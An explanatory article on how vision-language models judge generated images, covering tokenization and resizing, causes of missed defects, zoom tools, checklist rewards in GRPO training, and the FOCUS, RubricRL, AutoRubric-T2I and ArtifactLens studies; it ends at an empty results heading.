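# Image judges that zoom, call tools and reason before scoring: what they catch, what they miss and what they cost

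## How a vision-language judge scores an image and why it misses defects

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers of image generators use VLMs as judges by giving them a generated image and its prompt and asking them to score how good the image is. Benchmarks rank generators by these scores. Developers also use the scores to train generators, and a judge used this way is called a reward model.

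Generated images often contain defects, which are visible errors such as a hand with six fingers, a misspelled sign or a shadow that falls the wrong way. A blind spot is a kind of defect that a judge regularly fails to penalize, and even recent frontier models have them. Researchers have tried to fix blind spots by making the judge inspect the image more closely, using lists of points to check, enlarged crops, or outside software that finds objects and reads text. Whether these methods work depends on the step between the image file and the score at which information about the defect is lost.

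### From pixels to a score

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps from image to answer, which most current VLMs follow with small variations. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that stand for pieces of words. The visual tokens enter the language model with the text of the question, and the model predicts its answer one token at a time. A judge's score, such as "7 out of 10", is part of that predicted text and does not come from a separate measurement of the image.

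The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives exact sizes for one widely available model family, from Alibaba. Software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. The encoder processes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small network then merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one visual token covering 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-VL merges patches in the same way but uses larger ones, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the same image becomes 784 tokens, as *VTCBench* (2025) calculates. The first model in the series resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, whatever its original size, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

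Commercial models also resize images. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship, divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Its "high" detail setting allows 2,500 patches, so a 2048-pixel square shrinks to 1600 pixels a side. Its default setting keeps the full size. The older GPT-4o, at its default setting, shrinks any image whose shorter side exceeds 768 pixels. It reduces a 1024-pixel square, a common output of image generators, to 768 pixels a side, so a hand 84 pixels across shrinks to 63.

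### Scoring one image or comparing two

In pointwise scoring the judge receives one image and scores it by itself. In pairwise comparison it receives two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. People find the second task easier to do consistently, so the training data for reward models mostly consist of human choices between two images, even where the finished model scores images singly. The link between the two is usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one image:

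$$P(x_w \text{ preferred to } x_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\right)}}$$

Here $r(x,c)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the winner and the loser of a human comparison. Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring image a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible.

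A model of this kind outputs a continuous number, whereas a judge that writes its score as text typically answers yes or no or picks a value on a short scale, so two different images can easily get the same score. Such ties matter a great deal when the scores are used to train a generator.

Pairwise judges are also sensitive to the order of the images. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a reliable judge should keep its preference when the two images swap places. A judge that always picks the first image is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets 50% on every pair when both orders are counted. Average accuracy doesn't show which pairs a judge actually compared and which it guessed by position. Pairwise judging also scales badly, since ranking 24 images by comparing every pair takes 276 comparisons, while pointwise judging takes 24 scores.

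### Three causes of a blind spot

The simplest explanation for a missed defect is that the detail never reached the model, or reached it too small to make out. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, which they grouped by how much of the image the relevant text filled. GPT-4o answered 72.8% of questions correctly when the text filled between 0.5% and 5% of the image, and 65.8% when it filled less. (A hand 84 pixels wide and 84 pixels high fills about 0.7% of a 1024 × 1024 image.) They then cut out the smallest square around the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size and supplied it alongside the original. This raised accuracy on the smallest text to 75.6% for GPT-4o, and from 39.4% to 70.0% for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model with a low-resolution encoder. Since the question and the original image stayed the same, the size of the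 detail must have caused a good part of the errors.

In other cases the vision encoder captures a detail but the model doesn't use it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. Probes on the vision encoders of two small VLMs were at least 99.47% accurate on two tasks, one about a pair of circles and one about counting where lines cross. VLMs do poorly on the same tasks when they have to answer in words, so the encoders had captured the information and it was lost later. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the method by placing probes at the encoder, the connector and the output of the language model, which helps locate the stage where information is lost.

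Vision-language models (VLMs) sometimes fail because they attend to the wrong part of the image, but less often than one might expect. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights some tokens above others, and Zhang and colleagues found it concentrated on the correct region about as strongly for wrong answers as for right ones. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the same pattern in the deeper layers of several models. These results may not fully apply to judges, because the questions in the experiments named the thing to look at, while a judge rating an image's overall quality isn't told where to look. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) gives a reason to think this matters. It reports that VLMs use visual information much better when they can attach a familiar name to it, which they can't do for a defect such as a finger that bends backwards at the middle joint.

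The remaining cause is expectation. A VLM's training text and pictures include so many four-legged dogs that this pattern can override what the image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this effect with 91 familiar animals, each with one extra leg, at three image sizes. According to *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both strong reasoning models at the time, showed the bias.

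Each remedy suits some of these causes better than others. Cropping and zooming help when a detail is too small. A checklist of criteria that the judge must go through one by one helps when detail goes unused, because an item such as "count the fingers on each hand" specifies what to check and where. Longer reasoning before the score lets the judge work through such items, but it is doubtful how far text alone can improve perception, since the two "slow-thinking" models in *Vision language models are blind* generally did no better than ordinary ones. When the judge's expectations override what the image shows, the usual remedy is outside software. A detector finds named objects and returns a box around each, and optical character recognition (OCR) reads the letters in an image. A count of boxes does not depend on what the judge's language model finds likely, although a detector also makes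 errors and the judge may inherit them.

These matches between causes and remedies are approximate. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* found that some biased models corrected their answers after a prompt directed them to a specific area of the image, so a checklist may also reduce errors caused by a model's expectations. A wrong score also rarely shows which cause produced it.

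### What a zoom can and cannot add

In Qwen2.5-VL, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1024-by-1024 generated image takes up roughly 1,340 tokens. A hand measuring 84 by 84 pixels takes up only 9 of them if it lines up with the token grid. Cropping the hand and enlarging it to four times its width and height, or 336 by 336 pixels, raises the count to 144. Qwen3-VL has larger tokens, so the hand takes up about 7 before enlargement and 110 after. The enlargement adds no information, because software fills in the extra pixels by interpolating between the original ones.

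Zooming in likely helps because the encoder uses sixteen times as many patches for the same fingers, and the fingers reach a size at which it has learned to tell them apart. Lack of storage is probably not the reason, since each visual token in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL consists of 3,584 numbers, more than the 2,352 colour values in the area it covers. Enlarging the whole image would have the same effect, but a crop limits the extra computation to one region. Zhang and colleagues note that scaling an image up by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the number of patches by $\alpha^2$ and the computation for attention by $\alpha^4$, so a fourfold enlargement takes 256 times the attention computation.

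Kumar, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give some direct evidence in *Reinforcing VLMs to Use Tools for Detailed Visual Reasoning Under Resource Constraints*. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to call a tool, which is outside software that returns its output to the model. The tool crops a 400-by-400-pixel square around a given point in the image and enlarges it to the length of the image's longer side. In the evaluation, the tool cropped the same full-size images the model had received, so the crops contained no new information. Accuracy on a benchmark of small details still rose from 74.4% to 80.1%, but without the enlargement it fell back to about the level of the untrained model. The benchmark has only 191 questions, so the gain is about eleven more correct answers, and the method did not improve accuracy on a second benchmark with 4K and 8K images.

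During training, Kumar and colleagues shrank every image to at most 1024 pixels on its longer side to save memory on their four graphics processors, and the zoom tool could use only the shrunken copy. Suppose the original is 2048 pixels wide and contains our 84-pixel hand. In the copy, the hand is 42 pixels across, and its area falls from 7,056 pixels to 1,764. The tool enlarges its 400-pixel square to 1024 pixels, a factor of about 2.6, so the hand grows to about 108 pixels across and takes up about 15 tokens, more than the 9 it would take in the original. But a dark line one pixel wide between two fingers has already blended into the skin on either side, and enlargement only spreads the blend over a larger area. Kumar and colleagues did not measure this loss separately, but it follows from the shrinking. They suspect that the gap between small training images and large test images explains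 the poor result at 4K and 8K. To preserve fine detail, a judge's zoom tool should crop from the original file, before any resizing.

### From visual search to "thinking with images"

The idea of letting a VLM search an image goes back at least to December 2023, when Wu and Xie (2023) argued in *V** that the vision encoder had become a bottleneck. Encoders at the time were often trained on images of 224 or 336 pixels a side, and the models built on them could not zoom in. Wu and Xie's system, SEAL, adds a way to search the image for details. Its language model first checks whether the overall view is enough to answer the question. If not, the model lists the objects it needs, and a search procedure looks for each one. When the procedure cannot find an object directly, it uses visual cues or common sense to estimate where the object is likely to be, then splits the image into smaller pieces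 and examines the most promising piece first. Crops of the objects it finds, and their coordinates, go into a working memory that the language model uses to answer the question.

Wu and Xie tested SEAL on V* Bench, a set of 191 questions they built and that Kumar and colleagues later used. The images average 2246 by 1582 pixels, and each question asks about an attribute of a small object or the relative position of two. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, scored 55.0%, compared with 36.0% for random guessing. SEAL scored 75.4% with a much weaker language model, and people scored 99.0%. When Wu and Xie replaced the guided search with an off-the-shelf detector, the score dropped to about 62%, so both the crops and the search method contributed to SEAL's result. The guided search took 6.0 seconds per object on one graphics processor.

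SEAL combined separately trained parts. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate an image while reasoning, without a separate search model. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) gave the practice its popular name, and trade press such as The Decoder spread it. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V* Bench and called the benchmark largely solved. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that the models still made basic perception errors, sometimes after a correct series of tool calls, and performed redundant image manipulations. Both models are now deprecated.

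A score of 95.7% on V* Bench does not carry over to judging, because each question in the benchmark names the object to find. A judge has to look for an error without knowing whether there is one or what kind it might be, and it has to choose which of several hundred possible crops to inspect.

### When the score trains the generator

A judge that misses defects distorts benchmark rankings and, when used in training, shapes the next generator. In online reinforcement learning, the generator makes new images at every training step, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied it to flow-matching models, the dominant kind of image generator,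 which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. These steps are normally deterministic, so *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness to let the generator produce variations. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes explosive growth in such work since mid-2025.

GRPO never asks whether a score is high in absolute terms. The generator makes a group of $G$ images from one prompt, and each image receives an advantage, which *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) writes in essence as

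$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the judge's score for image $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of four portraits in which only image D has a six-fingered hand, and three judges who score it differently:

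| Judge | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the defect | 8, 8, 8, 4 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Misses it, and finds the images equally good | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Misses it, and prefers the lighting in D | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

When all four scores are equal, the numerators and the denominator are all zero. Implementations avoid dividing by zero by giving the denominator a small minimum value, as in *OR Else* (2026), and the advantages come out as zero. Some training recipes for language models discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses one that keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer. Either way, the scores from this group don't discourage the sixth finger, and the computation used to generate the four images, which may take dozens of steps each, is wasted. A perfect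 judge would also produce a tie if all four hands had six fingers. The last row of the table is worse than a tie because the generator learns to make more images like D.

Scores that nearly tie cause a different problem. If a judge with a continuous output gives 8.00, 8.00, 7.99 and 8.01, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns differences of a hundredth of a point into advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, almost as large as those from the judge that caught the defect. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage and replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons within the group, which are less sensitive to small fluctuations in the score. But if the judge also misses the sixth finger in these comparisons, image D may win on its lighting again.

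## Checklists and longer reasoning in the FOCUS test of frontier judges

The simplest way to make a judge examine an image more closely is to change its instructions. A developer can give it a checklist or let it reason for longer before scoring, without adding a cropping tool or a detector. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on four leading models of April 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Its benchmark, FOCUS, pairs good outputs with copies that each contain one known error, so a judge that treats the two alike has missed the error.

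### How FOCUS plants an error

FOCUS has 4,089 instances, of which 2,363 test judges of generated images and the rest test judges of written answers about images. To make the generated images, Khan and colleagues took 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks and had Gemini 3 Pro Image produce a picture for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for edits that would make the pictures wrong, and the image model carried them out. Human annotators compared each edited picture with its original. They accepted edits that introduced a subtle but meaningful error, rejected those whose error was glaring or made no sense, and labelled edits harmless if they deserved no penalty. This left 1,844 damaged images and 519 harmlessly edited ones.

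The errors are of 21 kinds, in four groups:

- Visual fidelity covers departures from the prompt, such as two bananas instead of one, or a glossy vase instead of a matte one.
- Scene coherence covers things that don't belong together, such as a digital multimeter in a Victorian laboratory.
- Physical plausibility covers broken physics and misused objects. In one image a bowling ball rests on a trampoline whose fabric stays flat.
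- Text rendering covers errors such as "Braethe" for "Breathe".

None of the 21 kinds of error in FOCUS is a malformed hand or face, so it doesn't directly test the six-fingered portrait. Many of its errors contradict something the prompt states. The trampoline prompt, for example, asks for fabric that stretches deeply under the ball. A judge could find such errors by checking each phrase of the prompt against the image, so they should be easier to find than defects the prompt doesn't mention.

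### Four prompts and two ways of judging

Khan and colleagues copied their judging prompts from common practice. The plain prompt names a few general factors and asks for a short explanation and a score from 1 to 5. A second version adds a rubric that describes what each score means, such as "only minor issues" for a 4. A third replaces the single score with a checklist, which the paper calls axes. The judge scores prompt adherence, text-image alignment, image quality, accuracy, completeness, safety and bias separately, and then gives an overall score. The fourth combines the checklist with the rubric. Each version also has a pairwise form, in which the judge sees the original and the damaged copy together and can pick either one, call them equally good or reject both.

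In pointwise scoring, a judge misses an error if it gives the damaged image the same score as the original. With a checklist, it misses the error only if every score relevant to that error stays the same. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and misses the error if it fails to pick the original alone. The table gives the percentage of damaged images that each judge missed.

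| Prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Pointwise, score descriptions | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Pointwise, checklist | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Pointwise, checklist and score descriptions | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Pairwise, general rules | 33.8 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
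| Pairwise, checklist | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Pairwise, checklist and rules | 18.0 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |

With the plain prompt, the judges missed about half of the errors. A checklist reduced this to about a third for Gemini and GPT-5.4 but helped Qwen much less. Descriptions of the scores made almost no difference by themselves, and Claude's misses rose by three points. Khan and colleagues didn't test why. A likely reason is that the descriptions explain how to grade an error but don't help the judge find one. A checklist at least makes the judge consider, say, completeness separately. However, part of its advantage may come from the metric, because a judge that gives several scores has several chances to change one of them.

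Pairwise comparison with a checklist did best, missing 18 to 26% of errors. The two images in a FOCUS pair are nearly identical except for the planted error. In online training, the generator makes the images independently from one prompt, so they also differ in pose, background and lighting, and comparing them probably helps less.

Khan and colleagues also gave the judges the original image as a reference while they scored the damaged copy. The judges missed 22 to 30% of the damaged copies, meaning they gave them a perfect score. They missed fewer when the reference was a different correct image for the same prompt. Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. Developers who train generators on open-ended prompts seldom have a correct image to supply, so using a reference is mostly useful for benchmarks.

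Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors with almost every prompt. It also wrote the edit instructions, and a related model generated the images, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with the material. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more errors than its high rank on general leaderboards suggests. Khan and colleagues advise developers to test a judge on their own task before choosing it.

Averaged over the judges and prompts, physical plausibility was the hardest group in both pointwise and pairwise judging, while scene coherence was the easiest. When a picture shows a heavy ball on a trampoline, for example, the judge has to work out what the fabric should look like and compare that with what is there. The trampoline already fills much of the picture, so zooming in would not obviously help.

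### The price of a more sensitive judge

A judge can reduce its misses simply by changing its score more often. The 519 harmless edits show how much of the improvement comes from this. Two standard measures describe the trade-off. Recall is the share of defective images that a judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound images that it wrongly flags. If any change of score counts as a flag, the results of Khan and colleagues convert into the following percentages for pointwise scoring:

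| Prompt and type of edit | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, damaging edits | 53.8 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.2 |
| Plain, harmless edits | 45.3 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 31.7 |
| Checklist and score descriptions, damaging edits | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 52.3 |
| Checklist and score descriptions, harmless edits | 60.4 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 43.1 |

The checklist made the judges change their scores more often, by similar amounts for damaging and harmless edits. With the plain prompt, they changed their scores 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points more often for damaging edits than for harmless ones. This gap was 9 to 14 points with the checklist alone, and only 5.4 to 9.2 points with both the checklist and score descriptions. By this measure, the checklist hardly improved the judges' ability to tell damaging edits from harmless ones.

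Some of these false alarms may be real flaws that the annotators overlooked, since an image model redraws parts of the picture during an edit and can introduce small flaws. Scores also vary from run to run, and having the judge score the same image twice would show by how much. But a training algorithm receives this variation along with the useful signal, and GRPO can magnify it.

Pairwise comparison has a worse problem with harmless edits. With the checklist alone, only 11 to 19% of these edits left the verdict unaffected, although the annotators considered the two images equally good. If the metric is the same for harmless and damaging edits, the judges chose the original as better in the other 81 to 89% of cases, more often than they chose it over a damaged copy (74 to 82%). Some of their success on damaged images may therefore come from a preference for unedited images. With the plain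 pairwise prompt, the judges showed fewer unjustified preferences but missed more of the damage.

### More reasoning did not help consistently

All of these results come from each model's highest reasoning setting. To test this choice, Khan and colleagues reran the strongest pointwise and pairwise prompts at low, medium and high settings. For generated images, pointwise judges did best at medium and missed many more errors at high. More reasoning generally made pairwise results worse. Only pointwise judging of written answers improved with more reasoning.

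Khan and colleagues had no reasoning traces to examine, so they could only speculate about the cause. The extra text may build on whatever the model took from the image at the start. If the model missed that the trampoline is flat, a longer analysis has no new information to correct the mistake and might make the judge more likely to accept the picture. The experiment doesn't rule out reasoning as a remedy, because it gave the judges more time without a closer view of the image.

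Khan and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether the Gemini judge's written explanations mentioned any mistake. In some cases, mostly in pointwise scoring, the judge had described an error but left the score unchanged. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, and the real improvement is probably smaller still, because the second model also accepted mentions of mistakes other than the planted error. In most misses, then, the judge did not detect the error, and a better way of turning its comments into a score would not have helped.

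### What changed since GPT-4V

Researchers started using VLMs to judge generated images soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023. *Exploring GPT-4 Vision for Text-to-Image Synthesis Evaluation* (2024) is an early example. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, July 2024) was a larger test of the judges themselves. It compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 and several open VLMs with small scoring models such as CLIP, which learn from large collections of captioned images to measure how well a picture matches a text.

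MJ-Bench also used pairs in which one image is verifiably better, and it did include distorted bodies. For its image quality pairs, Chen and colleagues used a detector to find hands, faces, limbs and torsos, masked one of them, and had an image model fill the gap with a distorted version. Other pairs combined a sharp picture with a blurred one. GPT-4o was the best judge on average. The small scoring models beat the open VLMs on image quality and on agreement with the prompt, while VLMs did better on safety and bias.

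Two weaknesses seen in MJ-Bench in 2024 reappear in FOCUS. VLMs in MJ-Bench gave better feedback when they saw both images at once, and so did the 2026 models in FOCUS when judging damaged images. Judges also had trouble expressing quality as a number. In MJ-Bench, VLMs were generally more accurate and stable when they rated in words, such as "good" or "poor", than on numerical scales. In FOCUS, about half of the planted errors did not change a plain 1-to-5 score.

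Comparing percentages from the two tests does not reveal how much judges have improved. MJ-Bench measures how often a judge prefers the better image, and it counts a preference only when the judge's separate scores for the two images differ by a minimum amount. The treatment of ties alone can change the result greatly. CLIP preferred the better image in 34.4% of the image quality pairs when ties counted against it and in 68.4% when Chen and colleagues left ties out. The damaged images also differ, since MJ-Bench used the image models of 2024, while FOCUS used a far better one to make errors that are easy to overlook. A judge could improve a lot between the two tests and still score lower on the newer one. MissingBench-Verified allows a more direct comparison for missing parts because it includes both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

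### A new checklist for every prompt

Because pairwise comparison takes a lot of compute in training, developers who use checklists as rewards tend to score each image by itself and make the checklist more specific than the one in FOCUS. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates a new checklist for each prompt. It asks OpenAI's o4-mini for ten criteria several times, shuffling the aspects to consider so that the same ones don't always come first. The model then picks the ten most relevant criteria from the combined list. It judges whether each generated image fully satisfies each criterion, and the reward is the share satisfied. The abstract mentions weights that adapt to the prompt, but the formula gives all ten criteria equal weight.

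This reward can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but one criterion that separates the images is enough to give GRPO a training signal. Suppose that three of four portraits satisfy all ten criteria and the six-fingered one fails a criterion about hands. The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as for scores of 8, 8, 8 and 4. If o4-mini wrote no criterion about hands, all four portraits get 1.0 and there is no training signal. Because o4-mini writes the criteria from the prompt, it can easily miss a defect that the prompt gives no reason to expect.

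Feng and colleagues trained four image generators with this reward and with six alternatives, keeping the rest of the training the same for each generator. On GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions, the checklist gave the best overall result for all four:

| Generator | Before training | Best alternative reward | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
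| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.524 | 0.573 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.909 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.897 |

For counting, the method depends on the judge. Training raised Phi3's counting score from 0.456 to 0.613, but the small Qwen2.5 generator's score slipped from 0.250 to 0.247. Feng and colleagues blame o4-mini, which miscounts objects in poor images, such as tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when they used the same checklist reward to choose the best four of eight images from the untrained generator, its counting score rose to 0.375. The judge could recognize better counts to some extent, but training did not make use of this ability.

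Ten human annotators also checked the criteria and answers for 100 prompts with ten criteria each. They found 98.1% of the criteria consistent with the prompt and agreed with 94.8% of o4-mini's answers. But each reward combines ten answers, so if errors were independent, about 41% of images would get at least one wrong answer, which is enough to create an advantage where there should be none. The agreement rate is also weak evidence that o4-mini catches unmet criteria, because if most images satisfy most criteria, a judge that always answers yes will agree with people most of the time.

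### One checklist learned from human choices

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, use one checklist for all prompts and choose its contents by how well they predict human preferences. They start with only 256 pairs of images for which people have picked a winner. Gemini 3 Flash explains why each winner is better and turns its explanations into general rules. A second VLM, usually the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, then checks every image against every rule. It answers yes or no, but the method uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes", which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The final score of image $x$ for prompt $c$ is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

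$$r(x,c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x,c)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of "yes" for rule $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that rule. To find the weights, Kao and colleagues minimize in essence

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much more probable "yes" is for the winner of pair $i$ than for the loser under rule $j$. The second part is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the weighted checklist as the score. It becomes small when the checklist ranks the winners above the losers. The first part charges for every unit of weight, with $\lambda$ setting the price, which pushes the weights of useless or duplicate rules to exactly zero.

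The method then selects 16 pairs that the current checklist ranks wrongly, and Gemini 3 Flash works out what the rules overlooked and proposes new ones. The method refits the weights, keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights, and runs this cycle for ten rounds. The final checklist is the one that did best on separate validation pairs. The whole procedure takes two to four hours on four graphics processors and doesn't train the judge.

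The main test used 1,000 image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, with winners chosen by experts. Without a checklist, the Qwen judge picked the right image in only 26.5% of pairs when it scored images singly and ties counted as errors. With half credit for ties, the figure is 58.0%, which implies that the judge gave equal scores in 63% of pairs. The learned checklist raised the result to 62.5%, so most of the 36-point gain came from breaking ties and about 4.5 points came from better judgment. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the checklist raised accuracy more, from 62.1% with half credit for ties to 71.4%. But the same model already reached 70.8% when it compared the two images directly, so for Gemini the checklist mainly brought single-image scoring up to the level of pairwise comparison.

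Kao and colleagues then used the Qwen judge and its checklist to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. This raised the score on short prompts from TIIF, a test of how well generators follow instructions, from 65.3% to 71.6%. Training with rewards from HPSv3, a model trained on a large set of human preferences, raised it to 68.8%. On short prompts from a second benchmark, UniGenBench++, checklist training raised the score from 61.0% to 62.7%, while HPSv3 training lowered it to 58.8%. In one example of HPSv3's failures, the generator trained on its scores was given a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person who wasn't in the prompt and still received a high reward. When 30 people compared images from four generators on 20 prompts, they chose the checklist-trained generator 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

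The checklist requires 20 judge calls per image, or roughly 20 times the computation of a plain pointwise judge. A training group of 24 images needs 480 calls, not far below the 552 needed to compare every pair in both orders, although a yes-or-no answer is much shorter than a written comparison.

The rules are in plain English, so a reader can see what the reward encourages. In the list that the Qwen judge used with preferences from HPSv3's data, the heaviest rule, with a weight of 1.52, rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth" over correct text and object counts when the image looks much better overall. A rule against random artifacts and melting features has a weight of 0.44, and no rule mentions hands. A generator trained on this list could learn to produce well-lit portraits with six fingers, because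 people who choose between whole images often forgive a small defect in an attractive picture.

The list for a larger Qwen judge does include a rule about hands, but the judging prompt could also prevent the judge from applying it. Under that prompt, the judge must answer yes whenever a rule mentions elements absent from the user's request. This keeps a rule about lettering from penalizing a landscape. But if the judge applied the instruction literally, it would also pass the sixth finger in a portrait whose request never mentioned hands.

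## A separate close-up check for each kind of defect in ArtifactLens

A judge given a checklist rule about hands still sees the hands as a small part of a large picture. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of defect its own check, which receives crops of the image. The system decides whether a generated image of people contains an anatomical defect, such as a deformed hand or an extra arm. It uses frozen VLMs, whose weights stay unchanged. Developers of earlier detectors mostly fine-tuned a model on 30,000 to 300,000 labelled images, and they may have to repeat this work when new generators make new kinds of errors.

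### From one image to one verdict

ArtifactLens consists of specialists, each of which checks for one kind of defect. The list of kinds comes from the labels in the developer's dataset. Each specialist works in four steps:

1. A detector called Grounding DINO searches the image for a fixed word. The word is "hand" for hand defects, "face" for face defects and "human" for everything else.
2. Software cuts out each box with a margin, because a body part is hard to judge without its surroundings. The margin on each side is 15% of the box for a person, 25% for a face and 50% for a hand, so a hand 84 pixels wide gives a crop 168 pixels wide.
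3. The VLM receives the crop together with the whole image and answers 1 for a defect or 0 for none.
4. The specialist reports a defect if any of its crops gets a 1.

The image counts as defective if any specialist reports a defect. In logic this is an "or", applied first to the crops and then to the specialists:

$$y = \bigvee_{k=1}^{K} \; \bigvee_{\ell=1}^{L_k} \; y_{k\ell}$$

Here $y_{k\ell}$ is specialist $k$'s answer for crop $\ell$, $K$ is the number of specialists and $L_k$ is the number of crops for specialist $k$. If any specialist gives a positive answer for any crop, $y$ equals 1.

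ArtifactLens places its crops by a fixed rule, whereas in systems such as Zoom-IQA and Q-DeepSight the model learns to choose them. A fixed rule needs no training and is easy to check, but it adds a crop even when the crop does harm. *LookWise* (2026) gives an example from ordinary question answering. A model correctly answered that speeding was prohibited in a street scene. When it also received a crop of the road signs, which read "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answered that slowing down was prohibited.

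### Labelled examples and a less cautious prompt

Each question to the VLM comes with ten example images and their correct labels, a technique known as in-context learning. For every new image, the system uses CLIP to find the most similar labelled images and selects a balanced mix of defective and sound ones. Burgess and colleagues also arrange the examples in "counterfactual pairs", two images that look alike but have opposite labels. The contrast should show the VLM what the label means.

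These pairs are only approximately counterfactual, because two separately generated portraits also differ in pose, clothing and lighting. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, built closer pairs by damaging one region of a good image. Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 candidates and kept just over 10,000. Li and colleagues used these pairs to train image generators directly, without a judge scoring new images during training.

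Each specialist's sound examples come only from images without any listed defect, so the hand specialist never gets an image with good hands and a bad leg as a sound example. It may therefore learn to react to defects in general. This would do little harm to the verdict on the whole image, but it would make the name of the specialist that flagged the image a less reliable guide to what is wrong with it.

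The system also searches for a better prompt for the judge. A language model writes several candidates, the system scores each on labelled validation images, and the language model uses the scores to write new ones. When Burgess and colleagues ran a standard version of this search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% of the candidates told the judge to report a defect only if it was very confident, and none encouraged it to report doubtful cases. VLMs already report too few defects, so most of the candidates were the wrong kind of prompt.

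ArtifactLens addresses this with full-spectrum prompting, which draws a random number between 0 and 100 for each initial candidate and requests an instruction with that confidence threshold. A threshold of 20, for example, tells the judge to report a defect even if it is only 20% confident. With this method, 74% of the candidates favoured catching more defects and 22% favoured caution. Simply asking for a mixture of strict and lenient prompts did not work.

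### Results on five benchmarks

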